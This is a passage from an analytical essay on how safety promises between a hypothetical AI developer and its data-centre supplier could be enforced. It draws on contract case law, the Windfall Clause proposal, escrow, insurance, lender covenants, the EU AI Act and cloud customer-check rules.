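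A procedure like Maskin's would not help, because it reveals only the parties' own payoffs. Honest reports of a $3 million cost to Orrin and no benefit to Fellgate would result in the waiver.

The companies also cannot solve the problem by forbidding waivers. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919), Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court wrote that "those who make a contract may unmake it", and that they may also unmake a clause against changes. Courts may now insist that the parties put an amendment in writing, but two willing companies can easily do that. Fellgate could also choose not to complain when Orrin skips the test.

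The companies would keep the test if they expected to pay more than a tenth of the outsiders' losses, or 3 out of 30. Most remedies either raise the share the companies pay or give someone else the right to object.

### What a court would award

Contract damages normally put the wronged party where it would have been if the other party had kept its promise. Fellgate would have been no better off if the promise had been kept, so it could recover almost nothing, however much the outsiders had lost.

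Even a party that badly wants a promise kept may recover little in court when it is broken. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), a couple let a company mine coal on their Oklahoma farm in return for royalties and a promise to restore the land. The company broke that promise. Restoration would have cost about $29,000 but would have raised the farm's value by only $300, so the state's highest court awarded the couple $300.

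A court can instead order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), an English coal merchant handed his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week. The nephew stopped paying after the merchant died. The merchant's estate had arguably lost nothing, but the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay the widow. The case shows that English courts can enforce a promise made for an outsider's benefit. However, the widow could sue in the estate's name because she was managing it, while Orrin's victims could not sue in Fellgate's name.

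Courts are also reluctant to supervise a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to keep a loss-making shop open, even though its lease required it to, partly because the parties might keep returning to court to argue about compliance. Courts are more willing to forbid something. Fellgate's lawyers would therefore find it easier to enforce a promise not to release an untested model than a promise to maintain a good testing programme.

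The outsiders may not be able to sue for themselves. In *H.R. Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had promised a city that it would supply water to the fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, and its owner blamed the company for failing to provide enough water. Cardozo, again writing for New York's highest court, held that the owner could not sue on the contract because the city and the company had not meant the company to be liable to every resident.

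The parties can give an outsider the right to enforce a term. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and nothing shows that the parties intended to prevent the outsider from enforcing it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Once the outsider has told the promisor that it accepts the benefit, the parties generally need its consent to remove the term, unless they reserved the right to remove it. The American Restatement has similar rules and also allows the parties to make a duty to an outsider unchangeable from the start.

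The law offers a way to prevent mutual waivers, but the companies have to adopt it when they sign. They would be unlikely to give millions of people the right to sue. Commercial contracts often exclude outsiders' rights altogether, as Microsoft's data template does by default.

### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is a detailed proposal for a contract that would benefit outsiders, although it concerns money rather than model safety. AI developers would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and would make that promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount would depend on a developer's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

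| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the developer donates |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion for the year. They estimate that the promise would have cost the developer about $650 million in 2019, assuming it then had a 1% chance of ever earning that much and discounting future payments by about 10% a year. A developer can therefore make the promise cheaply while a windfall seems remote, but could later owe hundreds of billions of dollars.

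The money would go to a distributor, an organisation that would spend it on the public's behalf. In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) make the distributor the other party to the contract. This improves on Fellgate's position, because the distributor loses its funding if the developer doesn't pay. The distributor's mission would also make it hard to justify accepting a small payment to cancel a large debt.

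Anthropic has made a pledge with a similar purpose, though it does not depend on extreme profits. In October 2026 it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, the fund would be an entity within the company, and Anthropic had not yet explained how it would be governed. If Anthropic controlled the fund, it would control both the party making the promise and the party receiving it, and there might be no independent party able to sue.

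### Would a court make the developer pay?

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, written by a law student, argues that English law offers no valuable remedy for many breaches of a Windfall Clause, and that this can't easily be fixed. The difficulty is greatest before the profits arrive. Suppose a developer sells a promising system to a company that never signed the clause. The body responsible for distributing the donations would have lost a chance of receiving them. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if they regard it as "remote speculation", and a judge might well take that view of a claim that one company is about to earn 1% of the world's income. A court would also be reluctant to undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

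A developer might then decide that breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. If it expected to owe $488 billion and thought it had a 40% chance of losing in court, a breach would cost it about $195 billion on average, plus legal fees.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered such a sale and reply that the price would itself count as profit, so the developer would owe a share of it. If a system was worth $3 trillion and the clause took two-thirds, selling it for $2 trillion would leave the shareholders with less than keeping it. This is a good answer when both sides value the system alike. But a government might value it much more than the developer does, or the shareholders might need money quickly. The shareholders could also take shares in the buyer instead of cash, which would make the developer's profit on the sale harder to establish.

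O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several other protections. The clause could count the profits of every subsidiary and make the developer pay the distributor's legal fees. It could also give the distributor a stake in the company, or access to any AI that would give the developer an advantage in court. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start and banning specific ways of escaping it. For example, the developer might have to give a day's notice before transferring technology in exchange for shares, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop it. Specific bans are probably safer than a general duty of good faith, which English judges often read narrowly.

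The criticism is much weaker once a developer has earned the profits. The distributor would then be claiming a sum that anyone could calculate from the accounts, so no judge could call it speculative.

By that time, however, the developer would have plenty of money for lawyers. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagines lawyers drafting the clause with $10 million to protect a windfall of $10 trillion, a million times their budget. For comparison, when McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in Britain, it spent several million dollars and they spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1. A reader replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, because the judge and the evidence matter more. That seems right for a simple debt, but less so for a complicated clause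 that could have many loopholes.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) formally models competing developers and reaches a more optimistic result. If all of them must give away part of the winnings, they compete for a smaller prize. The model suggests that developers would rarely want to withdraw from the clause, even after learning how capable their rivals were. But it mainly concerns developers for whom a windfall is still unlikely, while Leike worries about what a developer will do after it has won.

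A Windfall Clause is easier to enforce than Orrin's safety promise in one important way, because somebody is waiting to collect the money once profits arrive. The extra test only lowers the chance of an accident, and the people it protects may never know they were in danger.

### An outsider with the right to sue

Charities have a similar problem, because the people they are supposed to help usually can't sue them. In the United States, enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general, who have little incentive to act. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's founding documents give a named "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor its managers and sue them.

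Fellgate and Orrin could name a safety organisation in the same way. It would receive Orrin's test results, and the companies would need its consent to weaken any safety term. The organisation would lose no money if Orrin skipped the test, so the contract should let it seek an order against the release instead of relying on damages. Orrin should also have to pay the organisation's legal costs when the organisation wins, because a group with a $5 million budget could not otherwise afford to fight a company of Orrin's size.

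The organisation, like any independent decision-maker, would have to be forbidden to take money from either company. Requiring it to explain each waiver publicly would also make waivers harder to buy, though Orrin would probably object to publishing some of the reasons.

### Deposits, insurers and lenders

Orrin could also deposit money with an escrow agent, an independent company that holds it until certain conditions are met. If Orrin released an untested model, the agent would pay the deposit into a fund for victims. Nobody would have to prove how much the public had lost or collect from a bankrupt developer. The deposit deters Orrin when

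chance of losing the deposit × size of the deposit > cost of the test.

If Orrin thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, a deposit above $6 million is enough.

Escrow agents usually release money when both parties tell them to, which would let Fellgate and Orrin cancel the arrangement together. To prevent this, the safety panel would have to approve any release. A court might also strike down a very large deposit as a penalty, but English law has become more tolerant of fixed sums that exceed the loss. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces, even though it had lost nothing directly. Fellgate would have to show a similar interest in the safety of Orrin's models.

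An insurer that covers Orrin's liability to the public has its own reason to insist on the test. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had a financial interest in preventing explosions. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. If the test reduced the insurer's expected losses under Orrin's policy by $2 million, the insurer could offer at most $2 million off the premium, and Orrin would still prefer to skip the test. If the test reduced those losses by $10 million, the discount could easily cover its cost.

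An insurer would offer such a discount only if courts would hold Orrin liable for the harm and the insurer understood the danger. An insurer that can't estimate a new risk may exclude it from the policy. Orrin would then lose its cover when researchers described the new property in 2029, though the prospect of operating without insurance might persuade it to retrain.

Fellgate might already need its lenders' consent to waive a safety term, because banks that finance a data centre often require the borrower to get permission before changing its main customer contracts. But the lenders mostly want Orrin to keep paying, so they would be more likely to object to a halt than to a waiver.

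Lenders have agreed to protect outsiders before. Since 2003, banks that adopt the Equator Principles have required the developers of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, to assess environmental and social harm and to promise in their loan agreements to manage it. Similar principles for data centres could require an independent safety panel. The banks would still decide whether to enforce that requirement, and a bank that called in a $10 billion loan over a safety breach could lose much of the money it had lent.

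### Terms required by law

Legislation can overcome mutual waiver because the companies can't agree to repeal it. Article 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that companies use to select job applicants, to have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

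Suppose a recruitment company builds its software on Orrin's model. By 2030, the state of the art might include a test for the new property, and the company could then ask Orrin for the results. The law would have left the requirement open, much as a good contract does. But article 25(4) secures only information and assistance, and does not require Orrin's model to have the property. It is also doubtful that the rule applies to Fellgate, because renting out chips to train a general model is only remotely connected with any one recruitment product.

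Another approach is to make cloud providers check their customers, much as banks must. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for the US government to require such checks for advanced AI development. Heim and other colleagues would go further and have compute providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules. Fellgate could not sell Orrin an exemption from these duties if the law imposed them.

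The checks would work best for training, where a few large customers book chips for long periods. Ansari notes that they would be much harder to apply to models already in use, which receive huge numbers of small, automated requests. Inspecting each request, Ansari adds, would intrude on users' privacy. A bank-style check also mainly establishes who a customer is. Fellgate has known who Orrin is since 2027, so the check would reveal the missing property only if the law also required Orrin to report its test results.

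Several of these rules are not yet in force.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable models | extra duties for developers, presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations of training | in force |
| EU written agreements with suppliers | information, access and help for providers of high-risk systems | adopted, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US reporting by developers | reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | revoked |
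| US customer checks by cloud providers | identifying foreign customers and reporting some large training runs | proposed in January 2024 |

The National Law Review reported the European postponement in July 2026. The US Commerce Department had not finalized its customer-check rule when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

### Do suppliers have their own reasons to act?

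Fellgate might enforce a safety term without any of these arrangements. If Orrin's model caused a disaster, victims might sue Fellgate, other customers might leave, and legislators might impose strict new rules on data centres. On this view, the worked example is unrealistic because it assumes Fellgate is indifferent to the test.

Cloud companies have sometimes cut off customers to protect other people. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. In September 2022 Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had harassed people, days after defending its policy of serving such sites. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit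 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

These cases are evidence that suppliers respond to harm outside the contract. The people at risk were not customers, and the suppliers gave up business. But each supplier acted after the danger had become public, and under considerable pressure. A missing safety property in an unreleased model would attract no such attention unless someone at Orrin disclosed it. The customers also mattered much less to their suppliers than a leading AI developer does to the company that builds its data centres. Microsoft could disable a few services and keep the rest of its business with Israel's defence ministry.

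There has so far been no comparable case among AI developers. No cloud supplier has publicly claimed to have forced any of the 2026 pauses, though one might have made threats in private. Musk's statement about reclaiming compute shows that a supplier may at least want to appear willing to act.

Fellgate has little financial reason to enforce the term. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that Orrin's model will cause a scandal that costs Fellgate $1 billion in other business. The expected loss is $50 million. If the contract suspends Orrin's fee during a six-month halt, stopping Orrin costs Fellgate $1 billion. To justify that, Fellgate would need to expect a far worse scandal or care about harm to the public apart from its own losses. Fellgate also can't pay out more than it owns, so it would bear the smallest share of the harm in the largest disasters.

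Fellgate might be more willing to enforce the test if every cloud provider required it, since Orrin couldn't avoid it by switching providers. But providers that agreed to do this could face a competition investigation. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that even publicly encouraging rivals to sign a Windfall Clause carries some risk of an investigation in Britain, where an unlawful arrangement is void and can bring fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The post suggests asking the competition authority for informal advice first, which cloud providers could also do before agreeing on a common safety term.
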